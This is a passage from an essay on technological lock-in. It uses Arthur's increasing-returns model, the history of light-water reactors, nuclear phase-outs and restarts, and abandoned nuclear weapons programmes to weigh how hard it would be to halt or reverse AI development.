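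*b* + *r* × *n*_B > *a* + *r* × *n*_A, which is the same as *n*_B − *n*_A > (*a* − *b*) / *r*.

A customer who prefers A chooses B when B's lead in adopters exceeds her preference gap divided by the gain per adopter. If the gap is 10 and the gain is 0.5, B needs a lead of more than 20. Once B leads by 21, both groups choose it, so its lead grows with every customer and A never recovers.

Until then, the lead moves up and down like a gambler's winnings from coin tosses. If both groups have a gap of 10, each technology has an even chance of winning, and it takes 441 customers on average for one to win. Someone who knew every customer's preferences could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which. A technology is more likely to win if its supporters prefer it more strongly. If B's supporters had a gap of only 5 and A's still had 10, A would win about two times in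 three.

Intervening late can cost far more than intervening early. Suppose a government wants B to win and pays each customer just enough to choose it. If it starts before anyone has adopted either technology, it must pay the first customer 10 and each later customer a little less, and it can stop after 21 customers, having spent about 105. If A already leads by 100, the first payment is 60, the payments continue for 121 customers, and the total is about 3,630, nearly 35 times as much. This illustrates the part of Collingridge's dilemma that says control becomes expensive once a technology is established.

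Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the article, also describes technologies that get more expensive as they spread. Hydroelectric power is an example, because builders use the best dam sites first. Such technologies tend to share a market, and the effects of early chance events average out. He expects most ways of generating electricity to behave like this eventually, which matters for nuclear power.

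The model is highly simplified. It assumes that customers must choose before they know which technology will win, that nobody owns either technology or sells it at a loss to win the market, and that the gains from adoption never level off. If they do, both technologies may survive.

### How the light-water reactor got its lead

Nuclear reactors differ mainly in what carries away the heat and what slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Canada's CANDU design uses heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron, while the early British and French reactors used carbon dioxide gas for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons. Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that light-water reactors need enriched uranium. The early gas-cooled reactors and CANDU could run on natural uranium.

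More than four fifths of the world's operating reactors use light water. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light-water reactors dominate despite being considered inferior, largely because the US Navy adopted and developed them early for its submarines.

Admiral Hyman Rickover of the US Navy needed a compact reactor soon and was not concerned with cheap electricity. The submarine *Nautilus* went to sea in 1955 with a light-water reactor. The navy also tried liquid sodium as a coolant in a second submarine, *Seawolf*, but the system leaked and the navy replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one. Rickover then directed the first large American civilian plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 with a reactor adapted from plans for an aircraft carrier. The government paid for most of it. The government also had large enrichment plants from its weapons programme,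 so light-water reactors' need for enriched fuel was less of a drawback in the United States than in Britain or France.

In Arthur's terms, the first adopter had a strong preference that later customers did not share. An electricity company has no particular need for a reactor that fits inside a submarine, but it values a design whose problems someone else has already fixed.

Manufacturers added to the lead by selling below cost. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of about $66 million. General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants on similar terms and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. American companies then ordered around fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967, before they had much experience of running large ones. Few of the gains from learning had arrived by then, so buyers must have been acting partly on expectations.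 In Arthur's article, expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

The fixed-price sales look like a deliberate attempt to make light water the standard. Railway companies had done something similar with track width. *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010) quotes a review of Douglas Puffert's history of railway gauges, which found that companies understood that each adoption encouraged more, and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred. Small accidents matter less where large firms can foresee the tipping point and spend money to reach it first.

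Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* reports that gas-cooled reactors, a rival to the light-water design, at first seemed likely to dominate civilian nuclear power. Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make gas-graphite reactors the world's standard, according to a history by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. France made the last sale of such a reactor, to Spain, in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered the design.

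France gave up gas-graphite reactors in 1969 and went on to build 58 light-water reactors, initially under an American licence. Britain persisted with an improved gas-cooled design, but the first one it ordered, Dungeness B, was ordered in 1965 and delivered no electricity until 1983. The next plant Britain built after that series, Sizewell B, used light water. CANDU was the only serious rival to light water that survived. South Korea, Romania and Argentina, among others, bought CANDU reactors, and India built its own fleet from the design.

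### Whether the better reactor lost

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis object that people often mistake evidence that a choice lasted for evidence that it was wrong. An early choice may be costly to undo and still be as good as any other. It may also turn out worse than an alternative whose advantages nobody could have known about, which is regrettable but not a market failure. To show a market failure, one has to find a better option that people knew about, or could have known about, and a workable way for them to have chosen it. Even then, if getting everyone to switch would cost more than the benefit, staying put is the efficient choice.

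Paul David's best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. He argued that August Dvorak's layout is much faster, and that QWERTY survives only because typists train on the machines that offices own and offices buy the machines that typists know. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the evidence for Dvorak's layout is poor, so QWERTY may show only that an early choice lasted.

The reactor case supports lock-in better than the keyboard case does, but only partly. It is hard to dispute that the navy's choice gave light water a head start that affected what came later. *Path dependence* (2011), a post on the blog Offsetting Behaviour that is sympathetic to the critics, accepts that there is a reasonable case for lock-in here but asks whether light water was worse than the alternatives.

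Nobody can say with much confidence whether another design would have been better than the light-water reactor, because no rival received comparable investment. Gas-cooled reactors turn more of their heat into electricity, and CANDU heavy-water reactors can refuel without shutting down. But Britain spent years of public funding on gas-cooled reactors with poor results, and heavy water is expensive. France dropped its gas-graphite reactors even though it had a domestic industry to protect, which is evidence against the claim that buyers in the 1960s ignored a design they knew to be better.

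Reactor costs are also a problem for the learning half of the story. In Arthur's model, each adoption makes the next more attractive, yet reactors in the United States became more expensive as the industry gained experience. The energy researcher Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that costs rose even in France, where one state company built standard designs. Safety rules and growing complexity explain some of this. Light water reactors could still have gained on their rivals if the rivals' costs would have risen faster, but that is much harder to establish than falling costs would be.

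The critics' conclusion applies less well to reactors than to consumer goods. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets lock in inferior technologies, but added that less is known about choices made elsewhere. A navy, an atomic energy commission and several governments made most of the early choices about reactors. They faced little of the pressure that would push a private buyer to look for something better, so there is less reason to assume that they chose well.

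For the question of control, whether anyone could later have changed course matters more than whether light water was the worse design. The British and French cases suggest that a government could keep a different design going for as long as it was willing to pay for it, though both governments eventually became unwilling.

### Countries that closed reactors anyway

Austria and Germany had both chosen light water, and both gave up nuclear power altogether. Halting the technology proved easier than replacing the design.

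Austria finished a reactor of about 700 megawatts at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, then held a referendum on whether to switch it on. On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted against doing so by 1,606,308 to 1,576,839. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month. The plant had cost more than 5 billion schillings, and upkeep and other expenses eventually brought the total to about 14 billion, or roughly €1 billion.

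Despite the result, the owners kept the plant in working order until 1985 in the hope that politicians would change their minds. They then began to sell parts, some to German plants of the same type. Utilities built a coal-fired power station a few kilometres away at Dürnrohr, which burned coal until 2019. Austrians avoided the risks of a reactor but had three decades of coal smoke, and they still import some electricity from neighbours that have reactors.

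Germany's 17 reactors supplied over a fifth of its electricity in 2010. The government had agreed in 2000 to phase them out, but a later government extended their lives in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, that government closed eight of them almost at once, and in June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022. Russia's cuts in gas supply delayed the final closures by a few months, and the last three reactors shut down on 15 April 2023. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD at the time, 59% of Germans thought this was the wrong decision.

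The German government agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation, but the indirect costs were larger. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the closures that followed Fukushima. They found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost output, and they put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Germany still burned a great deal of coal in the years they studied. Renewable power has grown since, and coal generation fell after the final closures in 2023, although Germany also began to import more electricity than it exported.

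Arthur's distinction explains why Austria and Germany could give up nuclear power. Reactor designs compete with each other for engineers, suppliers and regulators, so one design tends to take over the market. Nuclear power as a whole competes with coal, gas, wind and imports, but they share the market. Households get the same electricity whatever produces it, so they did not have to learn anything or replace appliances when a reactor closed. The decision was expensive, but only a few power companies had to do the work of switching.

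### Restarts and the people they need

Several governments have since changed their minds. In May 2025 the Belgian parliament voted by 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, to repeal its 2003 phase-out law. Taiwan closed its last reactor the same month. In August, about 4.3 million Taiwanese voted to restart it and 1.5 million voted against, but the proposal needed around 5 million votes in favour to pass. In January 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called Germany's exit from nuclear power a serious strategic mistake.

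In the United States, demand for electricity from AI has made it worthwhile to reopen some closed nuclear plants. The owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor shut it in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap gas. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's output for 20 years, and its present owner, Constellation, committed about $1.6 billion to restarting it. Constellation later brought the target date forward to 2027. In October 2025 Google signed a 25-year agreement for power from the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which closed in 2020 and is due to restart in 2029. AI isn't behind every restart. The Palisades plant in Michigan, which closed in 2022, has a federal loan of up to $1.5 billion and contracts with rural electricity cooperatives.

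As with Zwentendorf before 1985, nobody had yet dismantled these plants. How well their owners had maintained them also mattered. Inspectors at Palisades found corrosion in many steam-generator tubes. The plant's owner, Holtec, had not kept the tubes in the protective chemical solution that operators normally use during a long shutdown, and it had to repair them before regulators would let the reactor run.

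Restarting a reactor depends on trained staff as much as on equipment. American regulators license reactor operators for a particular plant, and training takes well over a year. By the middle of 2025, Constellation had filled roughly two thirds of the jobs at Three Mile Island, partly with people who had worked there before. This was possible six years after the plant closed, but it would be much harder after twenty. In Japan, the operator of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restarted a reactor in January 2026 after nearly 14 years. Many of the control-room staff had never operated a running reactor. The company shut it down within a day because of an alarm and started it again in February.

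Germany's last nuclear plants would be harder to restart. Their owners have been dismantling them and have lost or reassigned many of the staff, and the company that ran Isar 2, in Bavaria, has ruled out bringing it back. A halt therefore becomes harder to reverse once maintenance ends, even if voters later change their minds. Keeping the option to restart means continuing to pay for idle machines.

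### The hardware lottery

Something similar to the navy's choice of reactor has happened in AI. In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than other ideas.

Neural networks, the method behind today's models, were Hooker's main example of an idea that succeeded late. Researchers had worked out the essential parts by the end of the 1980s, but general-purpose processors ran the networks too slowly. GPUs, chips that came from video games, solved this problem. They perform the same simple calculation on many numbers at once, which both drawing a picture and running a neural network require. Hooker points to a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, another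 team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

How well a method suits a chip depends on how often the chip can reuse each number it fetches from memory. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes about 2*n*³ operations but involves only 3*n*² numbers, including the result. With 4,096 rows, that is about 2,700 operations for every number moved. Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number, so this kind of multiplication keeps it busy. Even a clever method would leave the same chip idle nearly all the time if it used each number only once or twice.

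The transformer, the design behind current language models, consists mostly of multiplications of tables of numbers. During training it also processes all the words of a passage together, whereas the recurrent networks that preceded it had to go through them in order. Chipmakers have since added circuits specially for multiplying tables, which makes the chips suit transformers even better. Rival designs have also been adapted to the hardware. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer published in 2023, was reworked a year later so that more of its calculations would be table multiplications.

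David's conditions for path dependence fit AI hardware quite well. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* lists three: parts that have to work together, returns that grow as more people use the same technique, and investment that is hard to reverse. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's chips, Nvidia designs its next chips for that software, and both have spent a great deal on the arrangement.

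Careers add to the effect. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that scientists generally stay with established frameworks because they spent years learning them and can more easily show funders that familiar methods will work. A doctoral student who proposes a new kind of model will need a lot of computing to show that it compares well with a transformer, and the available computers favour the transformer. But Liebowitz and Margolis's objection also applies to Mabrok's claim that science is stuck with second-best theories, since he can't produce the better theories for comparison.

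AI is not tied to one chip supplier, since Google, Amazon and Huawei also design their own AI chips. But these chips, like Nvidia's, multiply tables of numbers very quickly, so a customer who leaves Nvidia will probably still run the same kind of model.

### Money already spent

Meta told investors in January 2026 that it expected to spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects, up from about $72 billion in 2025. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists path dependence among the ways AI could do lasting environmental harm. It cites a McKinsey forecast that the world's data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023, and an estimate that the cost of training leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

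Companies cannot recover this money by stopping, so it affects what they do next. Liebowitz and Margolis describe the ordinary case, which they consider efficient. A firm keeps using old equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running a replacement. Suppose a GPU cluster costs 4 in electricity and upkeep per unit of work, plus 6 for chips the owner has already paid for. A new kind of chip that does the same work for 5 in total would cost a newcomer half as much, but the owner will keep the old cluster because running it costs only 4.

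This protection lasts only as long as the equipment. A reactor can run for 60 years, while Amazon expects its chips and servers to last five or six. Each time an owner replaces them, it has to buy new equipment whichever chip it chooses, so a different kind of chip can compete on equal terms. Buildings and power contracts last longer, but they can serve almost any computer. Money already spent therefore ties companies to a particular chip for a few years and to large-scale computing for perhaps twenty.

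Investment in buildings gives AI companies a lasting reason to resist a halt. If a government ordered them to stop, they would lose the future income meant to pay for the buildings. Their lenders and the power companies that had expanded to supply them would lose income too. Germany's €2.4 billion in compensation to its nuclear operators is a small fraction of Meta's budget for one year. A government could refuse to compensate AI companies, but it would then face them in court and at elections. Hughes called this effect momentum, and the restarts at Three Mile Island and Duane Arnold extend it to the nuclear industry, which had been in decline.

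### Users who lose the skill to do without

Customers can also come to depend on AI because they lose the skills to work without it. In a 2025 study, doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI to help spot them, and in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so another change, such as in their workload, may explain the drop.

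A randomised experiment supports the same conclusion for people who are still learning. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. The experiment covered only one short session, so it does not measure how much skill people lose over years of use.

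Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, builds this loss into a version of Arthur's equation. The value to each user of delegating work to AI, when *n* people delegate, is

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*) / *C* + *r* × *n*.

Here *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *r* is the gain from doing what others do, as in Arthur's model. In that model the technology does not get worse as it spreads. In Hila's, quality declines as more people delegate, because errors go undetected and people lose the ability to judge the work. According to the text, this happens only beyond some level of adoption, but in the formula quality falls from the first user onwards.

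An example with invented numbers illustrates what the change does. Ten people write reports, and those who check the AI's work carefully get a quality of 12 for an effort of 2, which is worth 6. Delegating everything takes an effort of only 1, but quality drops from 12 by 0.8 for each person who delegates. Everyone also gains 0.3 for each person, including themselves, who works the same way they do.

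If all ten users check their work, each gets 9. One who starts delegating gets 11.5, so the others follow. Once all ten delegate, quality has fallen to 4 and each gets 7. Nobody goes back to checking, because doing so alone would yield only 6.3. These users are in the same trap as the ten actors in Butler's argument.

The gain from conformity leads all ten people to delegate. Without it, seven would delegate and three would keep checking, because an eighth delegator would get 5.6 instead of 6. In an office, this gain might come from shared tools and from deadlines that assume everyone uses AI.

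Hila calls the result "delegation lock-in" and expects it to be unstable if undetected errors pile up. Audits and rules on disclosing the use of AI could prevent it by changing what each user gains, and a minority who care about understanding their work might refuse to delegate anyway. This is all theory, with no data on whether or how fast quality falls. Better models could raise quality faster than careless users lower it, which would give people less reason to notice that their own ability to do the work had not improved.

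Lock-in may matter first in software. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects new path dependencies as AI systems take over writing and testing software. She notes that human developers traditionally left behind requirements, designs and code that somebody had approved, whereas AI agents generate many plans and drafts that they soon overwrite. A company that wanted people to take over such a program again might find that nobody had ever understood it.

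### Lock-in to one kind of AI and to AI itself

The evidence for lock-in is strongest for the kind of AI that people build. Transformers running on chips designed to multiply matrices have a lead in software, skills and manufacturing that a rival would find very expensive to overcome. But breaking that lock-in would only lead to a different kind of AI, perhaps one that was easier to control or used less power, just as a successful gas-cooled design would only have led to a different kind of reactor. A government could help break the lock-in by funding research on other designs, and judging by the model, it should do so before the next tipping point. Because chips are replaced regularly, it has more chances to encourage a switch than it had with reactors.

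Dependence on AI in general is a separate matter and is probably weaker for now. Most organisations that use AI did the same work without it a few years ago and still employ people who remember how. They could return to the old methods at some cost, as Austria turned to coal instead of nuclear power.

The comparison with electricity becomes less reassuring as the people who can do the work without AI leave. Coal plants could still generate power while Germany ran its reactors, but an accounting firm that has hired no trainees for ten years has no similar reserve of trained staff. Countries that gave up nuclear power also faced less competitive pressure than a country giving up AI would. Germany could import electricity from France, including nuclear power, at some financial loss. A country that gave up AI could also buy the results from abroad, but then it would have halted very little.

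Employers can slow the loss of skill by paying for practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that pilots were making more errors when they flew by hand, and it advised airlines to have them switch off the automatic systems more often in suitable conditions. This practice helped pilots stay able to land the plane if the automatic systems failed, though it made the practice flights themselves no cheaper or safer.

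## Nuclear weapons programmes that were abandoned and skills that were lost

Most states that have considered building nuclear weapons do not have them today. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that have at least explored a weapons programme since the late 1930s, and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. Bleek's summary at Harvard's Belfer Center puts the number that launched a programme at 17, and a reposted version puts it at 16. South Africa is the only one of the ten to have given up weapons it had built, so on either count just under half of the countries that launched a programme now have no nuclear weapons.

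Some of the 31 did little more than commission a study, and others stopped because somebody forced them to. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and international inspectors dismantled what remained of the Iraqi programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Sweden and South Africa are better tests of restraint, because both had the means and a military reason to continue but chose to stop.

### Sweden keeps its options open, then closes them

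Sweden's defence research institute began studying atomic weapons in 1945. The country was neutral, lay close to the Soviet Union, and had its own uranium and good physicists. In 1954 the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for a Swedish bomb, and officers later planned for about a hundred small weapons for use against an invasion. Sweden also designed reactors that could have produced plutonium from natural uranium, without American fuel. By the late 1950s its researchers expected to be able to build a bomb during the following decade.

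The ruling Social Democrats were divided. Their women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, came out against the bomb in 1956, and so did the foreign minister, Östen Undén. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, had leaned towards the weapon but did not want to split his party, so he put off the decision. From 1958 the government paid only for "protection research", officially the study of how to defend the country against nuclear attack. This research covered much of what a bomb designer would need to know, and funding it let both sides think they had not lost.

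The delay helped the opponents. Officers realised a bomb would compete with aircraft and tanks for the same budget. The United States discouraged the programme and offered cheap enriched fuel under inspection, which made light-water reactors more attractive to Swedish power companies than the home-grown design. Under a 1960 policy paper, the United States was also to be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or United Nations response. Historians disagree about whether this amounted to a guarantee, since the paper was secret and not binding, but Swedish officers cooperated quietly with NATO and many expected help. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970.

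Sweden did refrain from building nuclear weapons, but this was easier because a friendly country had them. A country that expects a nuclear-armed friend to defend it loses less by going without its own weapons. In the ten-actor example, an actor that stopped alone had no such protection.

### South Africa destroys six bombs

South Africa built six bombs from uranium it had enriched itself, and had started on a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme soon after taking office in 1989. Engineers had dismantled the weapons by the time inspectors arrived in late 1991, a few months after the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk did not tell the public about the programme until March 1993.

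By then the threat had shrunk. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia had become independent, and the Soviet Union was collapsing. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation. Critics suspect that his government gave up the bombs partly to keep them from a black majority government.

South Africa had already dismantled its nuclear weapons when inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked its account of them. The inspectors used the enrichment plant's old operating records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have produced, then compared that estimate with the amount South Africa declared. They found no sign that any was missing. They also watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. The government had shredded most of the design documents, which made the weapons harder to rebuild but also left the inspectors with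 less to check.

South Africa's nuclear skills outlasted the records of its weapons programme. In 2004 police found eleven shipping containers of uranium-enrichment equipment, meant for Libya, at a factory south of Johannesburg. Some of the businessmen involved had earlier supplied South Africa's own programme.

### The case for uninvention

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the inventing. They were disputing the common view that the bomb can't be uninvented because the knowledge is written down. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*.

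Part of their evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of bomb design. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. The nuclear physics had been fairly clear from the start, and much of the extra work was engineering.

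The sociologists also interviewed weapons designers at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. By the late 1980s the designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs left out important physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25% of it. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and one interviewee put the number of good designers in the country at about fifty. Another had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and had given up.

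Production relied on judgement too. Components picked up small nicks and scratches, and designers at Livermore had to decide whether each one mattered. They handled 150 to 200 requests a month for these decisions on each type of weapon.

The designers had a motive to stress their own experience, because many of them opposed a ban on testing. MacKenzie acknowledges this but adds that the few who favoured a ban described their work in much the same way.

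The history of later programmes is harder to dismiss as self-interested. The dates in *Knowing Machines* show that no country with somebody else's design was much faster than the Americans, as it should have been if written knowledge were enough.

| Programme | Started | First test | Years | Help with design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
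| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No significant contact with earlier designers |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | A few shredded but readable Soviet documents |

The Soviet and British teams both tried to copy the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet project, said the stolen information did not substantially reduce the number of experiments his team had to do. The British planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people and ended up with more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The British team changed the design twice and never made the exact copy it had wanted.

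These comparisons are rough. The countries differed in money and urgency, and all of them had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, which may have taken longer than designing the bomb. Livermore did not have that problem because it could draw on American stocks. It opened in September 1952 with formal access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first test, the following March, failed so badly that the tower holding the bomb was left standing. Its first success came in March 1955. Some of its early failures, however, came from deliberately trying new designs.

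From the mid-1970s, Iraq bought computers, software and precision equipment, mostly from Western companies, and collected the published literature, but it still had no weapon in 1991. The loss of its reactor partly explains this, though MacKenzie also cites a judgement that the programme's "nuclear Achilles heel" was a shortage of skilled people.

### How much would survive

There are good reasons to think "uninvention" is too strong a term, and the sociologists raise several of them. Every country in the table succeeded at its first test, which weakens the claim that the skill is hard to acquire. Later entrants also knew that a bomb was possible and which approaches had worked, so they could skip those that hadn't. Related skills survive in the nuclear power and conventional explosives industries. A group that could get the nuclear material might need far less skill to build one crude bomb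 than a state needs to build an arsenal.

A secret American experiment in the 1960s also counts against them. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, but nobody built it. The result is strong evidence that newcomers can recover the theory, but it doesn't show much about whether they can recover the engineering that occupied most of those 3,000 people at Los Alamos.

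Simulation might also preserve the skill. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and has since relied on computers and smaller experiments. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the weapons laboratories, describes how they train new scientists to look after devices they cannot test. He found that even a change of glue in an ageing weapon could alarm its designers. At about that time Linton Brooks, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), told Slate (*When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*) that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit on one bus.

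The weapons have outlasted most of the people who knew how to make them, but the institutions never stopped working. Testing whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented would require a long period with no laboratories at all, which no nuclear power has tried, though individual parts of the work have lapsed.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s, and the production buildings closed in the 1990s. By 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration planned to refurbish the warheads and needed Fogbank again.

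GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that NNSA had kept few records of how the material was made, that almost all the staff who knew had retired or left, and that the only facility remaining was a small pilot plant. NNSA nevertheless decided against developing a substitute, partly because it was confident it could make the material again.

The agency planned to open a new factory in March 2005 and spend two years relearning the process, but the factory opened about a year late. The agency had also stopped using the pilot plant for a time to save money for other weapons. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished in September 2008.

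GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to developing a substitute, and $24 million to keeping the warhead assembly plant ready and maintaining its technicians' skills while it had nothing to assemble.

Los Alamos later published an article about the episode, titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* notes that the cause was an impurity. One of the original ingredients had contained it, and the modern process removed it. Fogbank needed the impurity to work, but the people who made the material in the 1980s did not know this and could not have recorded it. Better records might therefore not have helped the agency.

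The significance of this loss is easily overstated. GAO mainly blames poor management of a risk that NNSA had recognised at the start. Staff at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation likewise objected to a newspaper article that treated the delay as proof of vanishing expertise. Some advocates of new warheads had used the loss as an argument for replacing the old ones. NNSA said, in answers the Center published, that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original. The $69 million is about 3% of what the agency spent on extending the lives of its warheads from 2003 to 2008. Forgetting how to make one material delayed a rich and determined government by about a year, while the rest of its weapons industry was still running.

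Larger gaps in production capacity take longer to close. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production* reports that one plant made up to 2,000 plutonium cores, or pits, a year until 1989, and that the United States made 29 for its stockpile over the next 25 years. Congress required production to reach 80 a year by 2027 and later moved the deadline to 2030. The National Nuclear Security Administration has said it will miss that deadline too.

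The weapons also need upkeep. Many contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half every 12.3 years, so a warhead left unserviced for ten years has 57% of its tritium remaining. Ukraine depended on Russia to service the Soviet warheads it inherited in 1991, which was one of several reasons it gave them up.

### What inspectors can detect

Inspectors can't see what a weapons designer knows, and fifty designers with computers fit in an ordinary office building. Producing plutonium or enriched uranium is much harder to hide. According to MacKenzie, 45,000 people worked on the American plutonium reactors at Hanford at the peak of construction. Enrichment plants are easier to conceal now, but they still need special equipment and a supply of uranium, and they leave traces.

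The IAEA's basic method is bookkeeping. Inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what a first bomb might require. This works well for fuel rods, which they can count, but less well for liquids in a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1%, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could be missing without inspectors noticing. So they also use cameras, seals and surprise visits.

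Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse the dust. Single particles can reveal how far somebody enriched uranium, or when they separated plutonium. In 1992 such evidence showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

North Korea also shows that detecting a weapons programme isn't always enough to stop it. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the country's plutonium production, with inspectors on site. The deal broke down in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had years of warning but found no way to stop the programme that they were willing to use.

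Lost skills would make such warnings more valuable, because others would have longer to notice and respond if a state had to relearn bomb-making and produce new material. MacKenzie compares tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and might steady an unstable situation.

### From the Baruch Plan to the end of New START

The first attempt to control the material was also the most ambitious. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. The authority would license and inspect all other nuclear activities, and no country would be able to veto penalties for violations. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

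The Soviet Union wanted to reverse the order, destroying the bombs first and introducing controls afterwards. This would have required the Americans to disarm before they could inspect the Soviet Union, whereas the American plan required the Soviets to open their country to inspection while only the United States had the bomb. Stalin's scientists were already working with Fuchs's documents, so Stalin might not have accepted any version. The UN commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further.

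Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries could keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members accepted inspection in return for help with nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. France and China stayed out at first, along with several states that had active weapons programmes. An essay on the history site Bunk calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier". The treaty became stronger as more countries joined and inspection improved.

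Agreements between the largest nuclear powers have been less durable. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year, but President Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty. The two countries are now free to add warheads, and each has fewer ways to find out whether the other is adding them.

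### What carries over to AI

AI also depends on skill, especially in chip factories, where much of it is tacit. A long enough ban would scatter the people who know how to train large models, and a later team would have to relearn part of the work. But someone who steals or keeps a copy of a finished model can run it the same day on suitable computers, whereas the Soviet Union still needed four years of work after it had Fuchs's diagram. The new owners may even be able to use the model to learn how to build the next one. Letting the skill lapse would therefore do little unless someone also dealt with the copies.

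Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium, since few companies can make them and large numbers of them need a lot of power. Inspectors could count them, and several proposals for verifying limits on AI start there. But the number of chips a given model needs falls as programmers find better methods, so any threshold would have to keep falling too, whereas the amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends mostly on physics. Training a forbidden model also leaves no residue on the chips for inspectors to detect, as work with plutonium does.

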